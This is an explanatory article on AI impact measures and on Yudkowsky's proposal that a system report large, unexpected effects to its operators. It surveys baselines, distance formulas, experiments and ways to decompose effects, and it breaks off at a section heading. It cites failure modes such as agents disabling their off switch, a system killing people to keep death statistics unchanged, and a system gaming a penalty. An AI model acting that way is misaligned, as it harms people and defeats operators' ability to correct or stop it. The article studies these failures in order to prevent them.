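# Impact measures for reporting large, unexpected consequences to operators

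## Reporting large effects instead of minimising them

An impact measure is a rule that assigns a size to the changes an AI system's action or plan would cause. AI safety researchers usually propose subtracting this size from the system's objective as a penalty, so that the system prefers plans that leave most of the world alone. The measure could also be used to sort a plan's effects by size, so that the operators (the people who give the system its task and can approve, change or stop its plan) hear about the large ones before the system acts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggested this use in the mid-2010s as a fallback in case nobody could make the penalty work.

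### Tasks and side effects

The suggestion comes from work on task-directed AI, systems that carry out limited orders from people rather than pursue open-ended goals of their own. Jessica Taylor gave "build a million houses" and "cure cancer" as examples in MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017). An order to learn human values and then do whatever people would endorse on reflection is too abstract to count. Even the concrete orders are fuzzy, because someone has to decide what makes a good house. Taylor expected the operators to put a moderate amount of work into clarifying the goal and evaluating the plan, while the system did most of the thinking.

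Yudkowsky's usual example was an order to paint every car on Earth pink and do nothing else. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, a page on Arbital, a website where he and others explained problems in AI alignment, he described ways a machine could carry out the order and still cause a disaster. It could paint the whole world pink to avoid missing anything that might be a car. It could use microscopic machines that keep copying themselves after the last car is painted. One reason he gave for still preferring task-directed systems is that operators can answer questions before and during the task.

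A side effect is a change the plan causes that is neither the goal nor a result of reaching it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase of water in its path. The designer can penalise knocking over the vase, but the robot could also short out sockets or damage walls, and no designer will think of everything. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment gives the system no reason to protect the rest, so the system will cause major disruption if that brings even a tiny gain on the task.

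Impact measures are meant to remove the need for a full list of bad effects. Nobody can reliably identify bad effects without detailed knowledge of what people care about, but the category of big effects may be simpler. If it is, a system that avoids big effects will also avoid the big bad ones, including those that no designer foresaw. A list of forbidden effects also becomes outdated, as Yudkowsky pointed out in Arbital's *Low impact*, because a system that gains new abilities can affect things nobody had reason to list.

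Yudkowsky (2015), in *Safe impact measure*, hoped that a limit on the total change in the world would also limit damage to the things people care about, since that damage is part of the total, without anyone having to know which part. He suggested that it is easy to imagine aliens with quite different values defining "big effects in general" in a way that humans would also find safe, whereas nobody would expect that of an alien list of bad effects. This is only an intuition. It also assumes, as Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) spell out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so change itself is a rough stand-in for harm.

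Defining "big" has proved hard in its own right. But suppose someone manages it.

### What a good measure would still get wrong

Suppose a system is told to cure cancer, and its impact measure gets the size of every effect right. The measure compares the plan's results with a baseline, often what would happen if the system did nothing. In that baseline, cancer keeps killing people. A cure would lower death rates, increase the population and reduce hospitals' income, and a correct measure has to score these as large effects. If the system is also told to keep its impact as low as possible, one way to lower the score, as Yudkowsky noted on the *Low impact* page at Arbital, is to cure the disease and then kill enough people to keep the annual death statistics unchanged.

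Falling death rates are a follow-on effect, a change that results from reaching the goal. Follow-on effects are usually the reason for the order. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, MIRI's 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, gives the example of a system ordered to build a house for a homeless family. The system should not tear down nearby houses for materials, which would be a large side effect, but it should let the family's circumstances improve, which is a large follow-on effect. A penalty on change applies to both. The family will live in the house for years, which will affect their careers and the local economy, and the system can avoid the penalty for those effects by building the house and keeping the family out of it. Taylor and colleagues expected the problem to be worst for large tasks, such as curing cancer.

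Lindner and colleagues discuss a small example of this problem. A robot is rewarded for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. The robot lifts the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken in the baseline. They trace this to how people write objectives: the designer rewards some sign that the task is complete but leaves out most of the consequences that made it worth doing, since nobody can list them all. The system gets no reward for those consequences, and the penalty discourages it from causing them. A different baseline can remove the robot's reason to put the vase back, but the one researchers have tried also removes the reason to take some sensible precautions, such as closing the front door on the way out.

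An obvious repair is to exempt follow-on effects, meaning whatever results from reaching the goal, but this exempts too much. The system would no longer be penalised when people notice that their cars are pink. However, if the paint consists of machines that copy themselves, whatever they consume after every car is pink also results from reaching the goal, so it is exempt too.

Taylor and colleagues thought that the causal structure of the system's own world-model might help to draw the line. An effect would count as follow-on if it lay causally downstream of the finished house. They expected most downstream effects to be intended and most others to be unintended, and conceded that the match is imperfect. Their examples, together with the paint, fill all four boxes:

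| | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-on effect | The family lives in the house and does better | The house collapses because the design was unsound; the pink paint keeps copying itself |
| Side effect | The system spends money on materials | The system strips nearby houses for materials |

A penalty should apply only to effects in the right-hand column. Facts about causation can tell us which row an effect belongs in, but not which column.

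Yudkowsky looked for a rule that would separate the columns without bringing in values. Most ways of painting cars pink lead people to notice the colour, and only a few strange ways lead to runaway copying, so perhaps the system should exempt consequences that are typical of completing the task. His counterexample was an order to shut down a nuclear power plant, where the operators would want the system to lean towards preventing any release of radioactivity, even one of typical size. He left open whether a better rule exists. If none does, a designer who wants the penalty to work needs the same detailed knowledge of human values that made the list of bad effects impractical. Lindner and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the measures researchers had built by 2021, all of which still needed some notion of value to give satisfactory results.

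### The fallback

Yudkowsky's first response keeps the penalty but has the operators approve good follow-on effects in advance. They could do this because a given task may have only a few such effects, such as people noticing that they feel healthier, or more people being alive and using resources. The system then minimises all other effects. This may work for a narrow task, but it depends on the operators thinking of every welcome effect beforehand, because the penalty gives the system an incentive to suppress any they forget.

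As a fallback, according to the Arbital page, a safe measure might "alert the operators to all large impacts sorted by size of impact" instead of minimising them. The operators would then know about every event that is large in the ordinary sense of the word.

Yudkowsky's proposal is only two sentences long and does not explain how the system would compile its list of effects or find out what the operators already know. It is still a considerable change of approach, because the measure now only has to determine how large an effect is. The operators, who have the values that the formula lacks, decide whether the effect is acceptable. A growing population and self-copying paint would both appear near the top of the list, and a person can easily tell them apart. The system also no longer gains anything by stopping the population from growing.

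*Low impact* is undated, but related pages help show when it was written. In *Safe impact measure*, last edited on 16 December 2015, Yudkowsky already wrote about singling out unusually dangerous actions for "alarms or vetos". Arbital's page on open subproblems offers a choice between a system that avoids all big impacts and one that checks them with the user. The MIRI agenda followed on 27 July 2016, when MIRI announced it in *New paper* (2016).

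In the agenda's passage on impact measures, Taylor and colleagues wanted a highly intelligent system to avoid large unintended side effects and to "notify us of any large impacts" that might result from achieving its goal. The reports in the agenda therefore concern follow-on effects, while the fallback covers large effects of every kind. Taylor and colleagues also suggested research on how to query the operators about whether a particular effect is acceptable. They wanted these queries for exactly the two cases where causation gives the wrong answer, so that the operators could object to the house that will later collapse and allow the spending on materials. Yudkowsky co-wrote the agenda, so it is a restatement of the idea by some of the same people, not independent support for it.

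In its announcement, MIRI sorted the agenda's topics by whether they reduce the system's autonomy. Systems that pause to consult operators before especially high-risk actions went into the group that reduces autonomy. Impact measures went into the other group, for cases where human oversight is not feasible. The fallback moves impact measures into the first group, since it uses the size of an effect to decide when the system should stop and ask. MIRI suggested using ambiguity to recognise high-risk cases, so that the system asks when its experience so far gives it little information about some fact or value it is trying to learn. Size is a different criterion, because a system may be quite sure about an effect that would astonish its operators.

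Both criteria serve a larger purpose. Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification* describes it as getting the system to find an acceptable plan and then letting the user confirm, through further questions, that the plan is acceptable. A penalty helps the system find such a plan, while reports help the user confirm it but, unlike a penalty, take up the operators' time.

### Penalty, limit or report

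One score can therefore do several jobs, and what makes a measure good enough depends on the job.

When an impact measure is used as a penalty, the system subtracts a multiple of the impact score from its objective and looks for the plan with the highest result. The designer has to choose the multiple. If it is too high, the system does nothing, and if it is too low, the penalty has no effect. The measure also has to be hard to exploit, because a capable planner that gains from a low score will tend to find plans that score low despite having large effects. Finally, the designer needs a way to exclude welcome effects from the score.

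Amodei and colleagues also mention a limited "budget" of impact. Under a fixed limit, the system gains nothing by shrinking a footprint that is already within the limit, so it has no reason to lock people out of their houses. But the limit then has to be set in absolute terms. A low limit may be enough for a robot that moves boxes, but it is hard to see what limit would help when the task is to make a very large change. A limit for curing cancer would have to be large enough to allow the cure's own welcome effects, and anything beyond that would leave room for harm. The limit would protect people only if it were very close to the size of those effects, which nobody knows in advance.

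In some ways, it is easier to design an impact measure for reporting than for use as a penalty. The scores only need to rank effects roughly and separate the large from the small, and nobody has to work out how much task reward a unit of impact is worth. It is also acceptable for good effects to score as high as bad ones. If the score isn't part of the system's objective, the system has no direct reason to exploit flaws in it, although a system that wants approval for its plan may have an indirect one. Reporting is harder in that it needs a separate score for each effect, whereas a penalty can use a single number for the whole outcome. Each effect also has to be an event that a person can recognise and judge.

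Yudkowsky set two conditions for a safe measure. It must capture every change that people might care about, with no odd case in which a "low impact" action destroys a great deal of value, and it must not raise so many false alarms that no strategy counts as low-impact. Both conditions also apply to reporting, but with different weights. A false alarm, meaning a reported effect that turns out to be acceptable, only takes an operator time to read and dismiss, whereas whatever a missed effect destroys is lost. So a measure for reporting should flag too many effects rather than too few, as long as the operators can keep up.

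Researchers have mostly overlooked this use. Barnett (2019) reviewed newer proposals in *Understanding Recent Impact Measures*, and the next post in that series listed four ways an impact measure might help, none of which was reporting. It could restrain a system that is still learning what people value, make training and testing safer, or limit the influence of systems with narrow jobs, such as answering questions or carrying out tasks. The fourth was that the research might clarify neighbouring concepts even if nobody ever built a working measure. Barnett came closest to reporting in a remark under this last item, which imagined researchers asking a question-answering AI how much impact an action would have, but he called the scenario highly unrealistic. Two years later, Lindner and colleagues likewise treated the score as a penalty throughout. They mentioned asking a human overseer which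 features of the environment the system may change, but as an alternative to measuring impact. Yudkowsky's fallback combines the two by using the measure to choose which questions to ask.

### The procedure

With a cure for cancer as the task, the reporting use runs in this order:

1. The system predicts the effects of its plan and breaks them down into separate events. Fewer people die, the population grows, hospitals lose income. If the cure is something that replicates, it may also go on replicating outside the patients.
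2. It scores each event with the impact measure, against a baseline.
3. It removes the events that the operators expect. Those that remain are unexpected effects, which the system predicts and the operators do not know about. The test is what the operators know, which is not the same as what they have approved: if they are aware that the population will grow, they need no alert about it.
4. It sorts the remaining events, largest first.
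5. It sends the operators a query about each event, starting from the top, and waits.
6. It acts on the answers. If the operators accept an effect, that part of the plan stands. If they refuse, the system drops the plan or changes it, and since a changed plan has effects of its own, the system goes back to predicting.

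## Measuring how large an effect is

To score the events on its list, the system needs a formula. Nearly every formula that researchers have proposed takes two outcomes, one with the plan and one in the baseline, and works out how far apart they are:

$$\text{impact} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,d(s, s')\,]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world after the plan, $s'$ is the state at the same moment in the baseline, and $d$ measures the distance between two states. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is a probability-weighted average over everything the system thinks might happen. To score one effect instead of a whole plan, $s$ is set to the baseline with only that effect added. Real effects interact, and splitting a score among them is a separate problem. The designer has to choose the baseline and the distance measure.

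### The baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the system began. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) showed the problem with this baseline in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, using a simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer, who eats it, while a robot only has to walk to a goal square. With two of the three distance measures they tried, a penalty for departing from the starting state made the robot take the dish off the belt, because nobody can restore a dish that the customer has eaten. In a report, the same baseline would list changes that the robot didn't cause as effects of its plan, including the customer eating the dish and the clock on the wall moving.

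The more common baseline is inaction. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) take this to mean that nobody ever succeeded in turning the AI on. They imagine the start signal passing through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. They also noticed that people who find the machine off will probably try again. The baseline would then contain the same plan carried out a little later, and even a huge effect would look small, so the baseline has to exclude second attempts. Later researchers mostly use a baseline in which the system is on but idle.

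*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced stepwise inaction so that a penalty would no longer make a robot that had rescued a vase from a conveyor belt put it back. At each step, the system compares acting with idling for that step, taking its past actions as given. This comparison can miss delayed effects. If the robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. The usual remedy is to simulate idling after each of the two options and compare the resulting futures. Even then, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, idling can be a poor standard. If the driver of a car on a winding road does nothing, the car will crash and any coffee in it will spill, so a system driving the car is not penalized for spilling the coffee.

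Reporting removes the main reason for the stepwise version, because a system that gains nothing from a low score has no reason to put the vase back. Operators deciding on a whole plan want to know how the world will differ with and without it, and a single comparison with plain inaction shows them this. The designer still has to define "doing nothing" for a system that is already driving a car, or every report will list avoiding a crash as the largest effect.

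### Four distances

**Divergence over chosen variables.** Armstrong and Levinstein describe the world by a very long list of variables, perhaps billions of them, as varied as possible. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They hope that no AI could gain much power without disturbing some of these. One of their formulas is

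$$D_{\text{var}} = \max_w \big|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\big|$$

$X$ means that the AI is on and $\neg X$ that it stays off. $V_w$ is the complete set of values that the variables take in a possible world $w$, and $P$ is probability. The score is the largest difference, from 0 to 1, between the two cases in the probability of any complete set of values. An impact is large if it makes some overall state of the world much more or much less likely. Because the formula compares complete sets of values, the number of variables that have changed doesn't affect the score.

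**Relative reachability.** Krakovna and colleagues start from the states that the agent could still bring about. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$r(x, y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\,[\gamma^{N}]$$

where $\pi$ is a way of acting, $N$ is the number of steps it takes to get from $x$ to $y$ that way, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor of at most 1. With $\gamma = 1$, reachability is simply the probability of ever getting there. With a smaller $\gamma$, slow routes count for less. The distance is the average loss of reachability over all states:

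$$D_{\text{reach}} = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{y \in S} \max\big(r(s', y) - r(s, y),\ 0\big)$$

$S$ is the set of all states and $|S|$ is the number of states. An impact is large if it puts many states out of reach. Gains in reachability count as zero. Averaging over states fixes a flaw in an older measure, which depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline and so gave the same maximum score for breaking one vase or a hundred.

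**Attainable utility preservation.** Turner and colleagues replace states with goals. They give the agent a set of extra goals and check how an action changes its ability to achieve them:

$$D_{\text{util}} = \frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(x, a) - Q_i(x, \varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(x, \varnothing)}$$

$Q_i(x, a)$ is the most reward the agent can expect from goal $i$ if it takes action $a$ in its current state $x$ and then pursues that goal as well as it can, with later rewards counting for less. $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing, and the denominator adjusts for the arbitrary units of reward. An impact is large if it makes many goals much easier or much harder to achieve. Gains count because a robot that avoids being shut down becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a measure of losses alone would score this as zero. The goals can be random, and in small grid worlds, five random goals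 were enough to prevent side effects.

**Future tasks.** Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reason that side effects matter because people may later want something else done in the same place. Apart from factors that set its weight against the current task, their reward is

$$A = \sum_i F(i)\ \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\, N_i(s'))}\big]$$

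$F(i)$ is the probability that the next task is task $i$, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the agent needs to complete it from state $s$. Because of the maximum, the agent earns credit for a task only once an imaginary second agent, starting from the baseline, has also finished it. A task that is impossible in the baseline therefore earns nothing, so the robot has no reason to save the sushi. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) turns the reward into a distance by subtracting it from 1. An impact is then large if it makes likely future tasks slower or impossible.

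If the world has no chance events and all tasks are equally likely, this distance differs from relative reachability only by an amount that depends on the baseline, so both measures rank the effects of a plan in the same order. The future-task version mainly adds $F$, which a designer could use to favour the tasks that people are likely to want. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning $F$ from human feedback, which would bring knowledge of human values back into the measure.

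### Fifty books, a vase and a master key

Suppose a robot tidying an office moves fifty books that it can put back, breaks a vase, and takes a master key off its hook. The largest effect would probably be moving the books if the system counts changes, breaking the vase if it counts lost possibilities, and taking the key if it counts changes in ability.

A small model is enough to check this. The office has 52 features with two values each. Each book is in place or moved, the vase is whole or broken, and the key is on its hook or in the robot's hand. The robot can change any feature in one step, except that it cannot mend the vase, and it predicts everything with certainty. To measure attainable utility, we use ten goals for the robot. One requires all the books to be in place, one requires the vase to be whole, and eight require access to rooms that the master key opens. Each goal is worth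 1 if the robot can achieve it at once, and every extra step multiplies this by 0.99. The attainable-utility scores below are sums of changes and omit the denominator, which is the same for all three effects.

| Rule | Fifty books | Vase | Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of changed features | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Armstrong and Levinstein's divergence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Relative reachability, no discount | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
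| Relative reachability, discount 0.99 | 0.022 | 0.387 | 0.004 |
| Attainable utility, key available at any time | 0.395 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Attainable utility, key available only now | 0.395 | 1 | 8 |

Counting changed features ranks the books first only because of how the model describes the office. If the model included the position of each of the vase's two hundred fragments, the vase would rank first. Armstrong and Levinstein's formula scores all three events equally, because the state with everything in place has probability 1 in the baseline and probability 0 after any of the events.

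Relative reachability ranks the vase first, as expected. Without a discount, the vase scores one half, because it is whole in half of the office's possible states, and the books score zero, because the robot can put them back. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the books score a little, because putting them back takes fifty steps. A steep enough discount reverses the order, and at 0.7 per step the books score about a third more than the vase.

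The same arithmetic can understate how much worse a death is than a broken vase. Suppose the model also contains a person who can be in any of a million conditions, one of which is being dead. With no discount, the person's death removes all but a millionth of the states and scores just under 1. That correctly ranks it above the broken vase, but with less than twice the score. If the model describes people only as alive or dead, a death and a broken vase get the same score.

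Attainable utility is least reliable for the master key. It ranks taking the key first if the robot could not have got it later, for instance because a guard is about to lock it away, but last if the key would stay on its hook. In that case the robot could still fetch the key later in one step, so taking it now improves each of the eight goals by only 0.01. In effect, the formula counts power that the robot could take at any moment as power it already has. Operators would probably still want to know that the robot plans to take the key.

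Turner and colleagues met a version of this problem with a robot that had two steps to disable its off switch before the switch shut it down. Disabling the switch on the first step scored only 1, because an idle robot could still have disabled it on the second. Compared with an actual shutdown, at the discount they used, the score should have been 250. They solved this by simulating several idle steps on both branches, so that the chance to disable the switch runs out in the idle branch. The same fix works for the key if the guard comes within the simulated time, but not if the key stays on its hook.

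The scores also depend on the choice of goals. If only one goal is behind a locked door, the key can at best tie with the vase, and if none are, the key scores zero. So the guess that the key scores higher than the vase holds only if the robot would otherwise lose access to the key and at least two of the goals need it.

### What changes when only the order matters

Armstrong and Levinstein explain that finding the right weight for a penalty is dangerous. The obvious method is to start with a weight so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. A designer could lower it a million times without any result, and the next reduction could skip the safe range and lead to dangerous behaviour. In some cases there may be no safe range, because the mere news that the AI has acted could have large effects. A system that only reports needs no weight, so it avoids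 this search.

Reporting also depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. If Armstrong and Levinstein's list of variables included twenty unrelated coin flips, every score in the table's second row would shrink to about one in a million. A designer using the scores as a penalty would have to reset the penalty weight, but the order would stay the same. It also doesn't matter that a death scores less than twice as much as a vase, as long as it scores more.

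The designer still has to choose the variables, goals and discount, and the example shows that each choice can change the order. The units can also change it. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose AI is penalised for each kilogram of waste, whether it is oxygen or poison, and may therefore choose a reaction that makes a small amount of very toxic waste. A report sorted by mass would list a tonne of oxygen above a kilogram of poison. Both would be on the list, which is better than a penalty that favours the poison, but the operators would reach the poison later.

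Near the end of their review, Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high score could signal that the designer should give feedback. They think this might help when the task's reward conflicts with the penalty. They don't work out which effects the system should ask about or in what order.

### When every effect is large

Yudkowsky gives two conditions for a safe measure. It should miss nothing important, ideally even if the system suddenly gained perfect control over every particle in the universe, and it should still give some strategies a low score. These conditions are hard to meet together because the easiest way to miss nothing is to count everything, and then every strategy scores high.

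Counting the particles that an action affects fails because every action affects everything it can reach, so all actions get the same score. As Yudkowsky notes, a one-gram weight on Earth accelerates the Moon towards it by about $4 \times 10^{-31}$ metres per second squared, and a sneeze very slightly affects atoms in distant galaxies. Adding up how far the particles move is no better, because the weather is chaotic and a small disturbance grows until it has changed the paths of nearly all of the roughly $10^{44}$ air molecules on Earth. Moving fifty books and breaking the vase would then get almost the same score, $10^{44}$ plus 50 and $10^{44}$ plus 1.

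This problem is called saturation. When a saturated measure is used as a penalty, the penalty either stops the system from doing anything or, if the designer lowers its weight enough to allow action, no longer prevents harmful plans. In a report, the system can still sort the effects, but the order is meaningless because it depends on rounding errors and chance movements of the air.

Armstrong and Levinstein propose counting only the changes that someone could predict in advance. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice partly as a result, and Alice wins. If the system compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, it counts the election result as an effect of the breakfast. Comparing probabilities instead gives the breakfast almost no impact, because Alice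 had about the same chance of winning with either food. Lindner and colleagues recommended the same approach, and as far as they knew in 2021, nobody had built a measure that way.

The repair works for the weather example. Walking across a room changes where next year's hurricanes will form, but the system can't predict how, so walking scores close to zero. Steering a hurricane towards a city might raise the probability of a strike from 0.1% to 90%, so it scores very high.

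Harm spread thinly over many people is harder to measure. Suppose a plan would leak a chemical into the water of a city of one million people, raising each person's lifetime chance of getting cancer from 40% to 40.01%. Nobody's risk changes noticeably, and the system cannot predict who will become ill because of the leak, yet it should expect a hundred extra cases. These are fairly hard to detect even in the total. If the cases are independent, the total has a standard deviation of about 490, so the leak raises the probability of exceeding the old median only from 50% to about 58%. A system that compares *expected* totals will find all hundred extra cases, but only if someone has included the number of cancer cases in its list of variables.

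The repair also depends on how well the system predicts. Armstrong and Levinstein admit that an AI's limitations make their method easier, because the two probabilities stay close together when the AI cannot trace the consequences. Lindner and colleagues conclude that saturation gets worse as systems improve. A system with an excellent model of the voter would foresee that the apricots elect Alice. Operators would surely want to hear about that, but not about the thousands of changes in wind and cloud that a system with an equally good model of the weather could foresee. Making the system worse at prediction would not solve the problem, because it would then also miss harm.

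Foreseeable effects can also be large in ways nobody minds. Naiff and Goel discuss an AI that realises its actions have pushed the Earth very slightly off balance and will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. The AI can estimate the shift, so it counts as foreseeable. Killing every human being would be trivial in comparison if effects were measured by the mass they move. Naiff and Goel conclude that a measure needs to specify somehow what is relevant to people. The problem is less severe for reporting if the system scores the two effects separately, because both will then be on the list. But a plan could have many such physical effects, and all of them would be listed above the deaths.

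Attainable utility should be less prone to saturation than a comparison of exact states. If a state includes the position of every air molecule, two branches with different weather will probably never lead to the same state again, so every action makes nearly every previously reachable state unreachable. Attainable utility depends on what the robot can achieve, and a change in the breeze hardly affects whether it can put books on a shelf. The best evidence on this comes from a video game.

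### What the experiments tested

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained agents in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, where grid cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The patterns can be chaotic, and an agent can disturb them just by coming close. The agent earned points for tasks such as building grey cells in marked areas or removing red ones, and its reward did not depend on the green cells. For each run, the researchers measured how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been if the agent had never acted. The researchers had decided that the green cells mattered, and they did not give this score to any agent.

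One experiment compared an agent with no penalty to one with an attainable-utility penalty and one penalized for every cell that differed from its starting value. The attainable-utility agent had a single extra goal, taken from a small neural network trained on 100,000 steps of random exploration. Most agents trained for five million steps on sets of eight levels.

On the easiest building task, attainable utility cut side effects to 27.8% of what they were without a penalty. On a harder building task, it cut them to 63% and earned less reward, and on the task of removing red cells it prevented only about a quarter of the damage. On these last two tasks, the simple penalty on changed cells protected green cells better than attainable utility did, though it earned less reward. Little changes in those tasks unless the agent causes it, so the amount of change from the starting state is a good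 indicator of damage.

The last task had sources that produced yellow cells at random. The agent with the simple penalty wandered and usually earned nothing, while the agent with the attainable utility penalty earned 111% of the reward of the agent without a penalty and caused 39% of its side effects. This fits the idea that a measure of ability works better in a world that changes by itself. However, the two penalties also used different baselines, which may explain some of the difference.

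The 2019 grid-world experiments support counting gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues tested seven agents in five small worlds, including the one with the off switch. Only the full version of attainable utility, with stepwise inaction and simulated idle steps, passed all five tests. The version that counted only losses disabled the off switch, and so did relative reachability.

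All of these experiments tested penalties. They show that an agent behaves better when it is penalized for high scores, but they don't show that the scores rank effects sensibly. An agent can learn to leave the green cells alone even if the measure gives a small broken pattern a higher score than a large one. Also, the SafeLife agent's extra goal was the output of a neural network, so an operator could not have used a high score on it to work out what had gone wrong.

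Newer work has kept the penalty. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses stepwise inaction in this way. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the extra goals in the attainable-utility formula with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller AI models, and subtract the result from the agent's own score. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether any of the four measures ranks a plan's effects in an order people would find useful.

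The closest thing to such a test covers household-style hazards rather than impact. For *CAPSafe* (2026), a set of safety tests for AI systems that plan physical actions, two language models rated the severity of hazards from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted the ratings into four levels. People compared 30 pairs of hazards and agreed with the resulting order for 28 of them (93.3%). Each pair came from two different levels, which left out the closest calls. Another model's judgments matched the order for 84% of all such pairs. Severity also differs from size. Language models learn from human writing, so their ratings probably reflect what people care about, and an impact measure was supposed to work without that knowledge.

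*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) more explicitly grades the actions of AI agents that use software tools. Its scale is based on three questions: whether anyone can undo the action, whether it affects anything beyond the user's own files and accounts, and whether it gives someone new access or abilities. The question about undoing separates the vase from the books, and the question about access picks out the key even if it would have stayed on its hook. People chose these questions because they already knew which kinds of change tend to matter.

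## Listing the effects the operators do not expect

Researchers built impact measures to compare whole plans, so each measure gives a plan a single number. Operators who learn that a plan scores 340 can refuse it, but they cannot tell which effects to ask about. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) describes a similar problem in research on interventions, where an estimate of how many people a policy harms does not show whether the harm runs through one pathway that somebody could change. A report needs to list each event separately and give its size.

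### From one score to separate entries

The simplest approach is to score each variable in the system's description of the world separately. This misses changes in how variables are correlated. Suppose a hospital has a main generator and a backup, and each fails on 1% of days, independently of the other. Both fail on one day in ten thousand. A plan then puts them under a shared controller, so they always fail on the same days. Each generator still fails on 1% of days, so it scores zero, but the hospital loses power a hundred times as often. The scores would reveal this if someone had thought to include a variable for whether the hospital has power.

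Changes to a single variable can also cancel out over time. In an example in *Dynamic causal inference with time series data* (2026), an intervention first raised a quantity and then slowed its growth, and the curve of the total effect hid these opposing effects. The researchers could separate them, but each one's share of the total depended on which components they had chosen.

Attainable utility already adds up one term for each extra goal, and each term could become an entry in the report. But the terms correspond to goals, not events, so one event can change many terms. In the office example, taking the master key changed eight terms, one for each goal that needed a locked room. The effects of several events can also cancel out within one term. If a robot blocks one corridor and unlocks another, it may still need the same time to reach a certain room, so the term for that goal is zero.

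A third approach removes one step of the plan and measures again, which ties each score to something the operators can change. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026) does this for the losses of AI agents in finance. It repairs one message or replaces one decision, then runs the same agent on the same case again. It can hold everything else fixed because the delivery schedule is an input to the test. A system that plans a cancer cure would have to use its own model of the world for both runs.

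Steps can interact, however. Suppose a plan opens two valves and floods a field, an effect of size 100. The score of each valve depends on the method and on how the valves work together:

| Method | Either valve is enough | Both valves are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Add one step to the baseline | 100 and 100 | 0 and 0 |
| Remove one step from the plan | 0 and 0 | 100 and 100 |
| Shapley value | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |

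If opening either valve is enough to cause a flood, removing one of those steps from the plan changes nothing, so the report omits the flood. Adding steps to the baseline one at a time catches that flood but misses one that needs both valves open. The system could use both methods and keep the higher score, but it would still miss the flood if a field has three valves and floods when any two are open. Opening one valve alone does not flood the field, and closing one of the three leaves two open.

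The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that *CausalLoss-Fin* uses to divide a joint effect among messages, does not have this gap. It adds the steps one at a time in every possible order and averages what each step contributes when its turn comes:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_R \big[v(B_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(B_i^R)\big]$$

$R$ is an order of the $n$ steps, $B_i^R$ is the set of steps that come before step $i$ in that order, and $v$ is the impact of carrying out only the steps in a given set. The shares add up to the total. An exact calculation needs the impact of every combination of steps, about a million for a plan with 20 steps and about $10^{15}$ for one with 50. A random sample of orders gives an estimate.

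The larger problem is that dividing an effect among its causes makes it look smaller. If the flood has size 100 and it takes twenty valves to cause it, each valve scores only 5. It is better to list the flood as one entry of size 100 and name the valves as its causes.

Operators would also want to know how a step leads to the outcome. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) describes a simulated grid in which a planner tells another agent which object to pick up. Changing the planner's instruction had the same total effect as changing the pickup. But the instruction affected the outcome only through the agents' responses, while the pickup could also affect it through the environment.

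### One effect or a hundred

Listing the flood as one effect assumes that someone has decided it is one event. Such decisions can change the order of the report even when the plan and the measure stay the same. Suppose a plan would bankrupt a medicine supplier, so that a hundred towns would each lose their only pharmacy, and would also close a motorway for a week, which scores 5. If the system lists the pharmacy closures as one effect of size 100, they are at the top of the report. If it lists each town separately, with a score of 1, the motorway closure is above all of them. With twenty other effects scoring between 2 and 5, the first pharmacy closure is in twenty-second place.

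This calculation assumes that sizes add up, which is not true of every measure. Under relative reachability without a discount, breaking the office vase scored 0.5, and breaking a hundred vases would score just under 1 as a single entry, less than twice as much. Listed separately, the hundred vases would fill a hundred places in the report, ahead of every effect that scores less than 0.5. Splitting an effect can therefore bury it when sizes add up, but under relative reachability it can push other effects down the report.

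If the report merged all effects, its top entry would be "the economy changes", which would have an enormous score but give operators nothing specific to judge. Grouping effects by cause is a sensible default, because changing one step of the plan may prevent a whole group. But operators may accept the loss of a pharmacy in a town with a hospital and refuse it on a remote island, even if both losses have the same cause. Ideally, two events would share an entry only if the operators would give the same answer about both, but predicting their answers takes the knowledge of human values that impact measures were supposed to avoid needing. A nested report would reduce this problem by ranking groups by their total size and showing the largest members of each group underneath.

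### Removing what the operators expect

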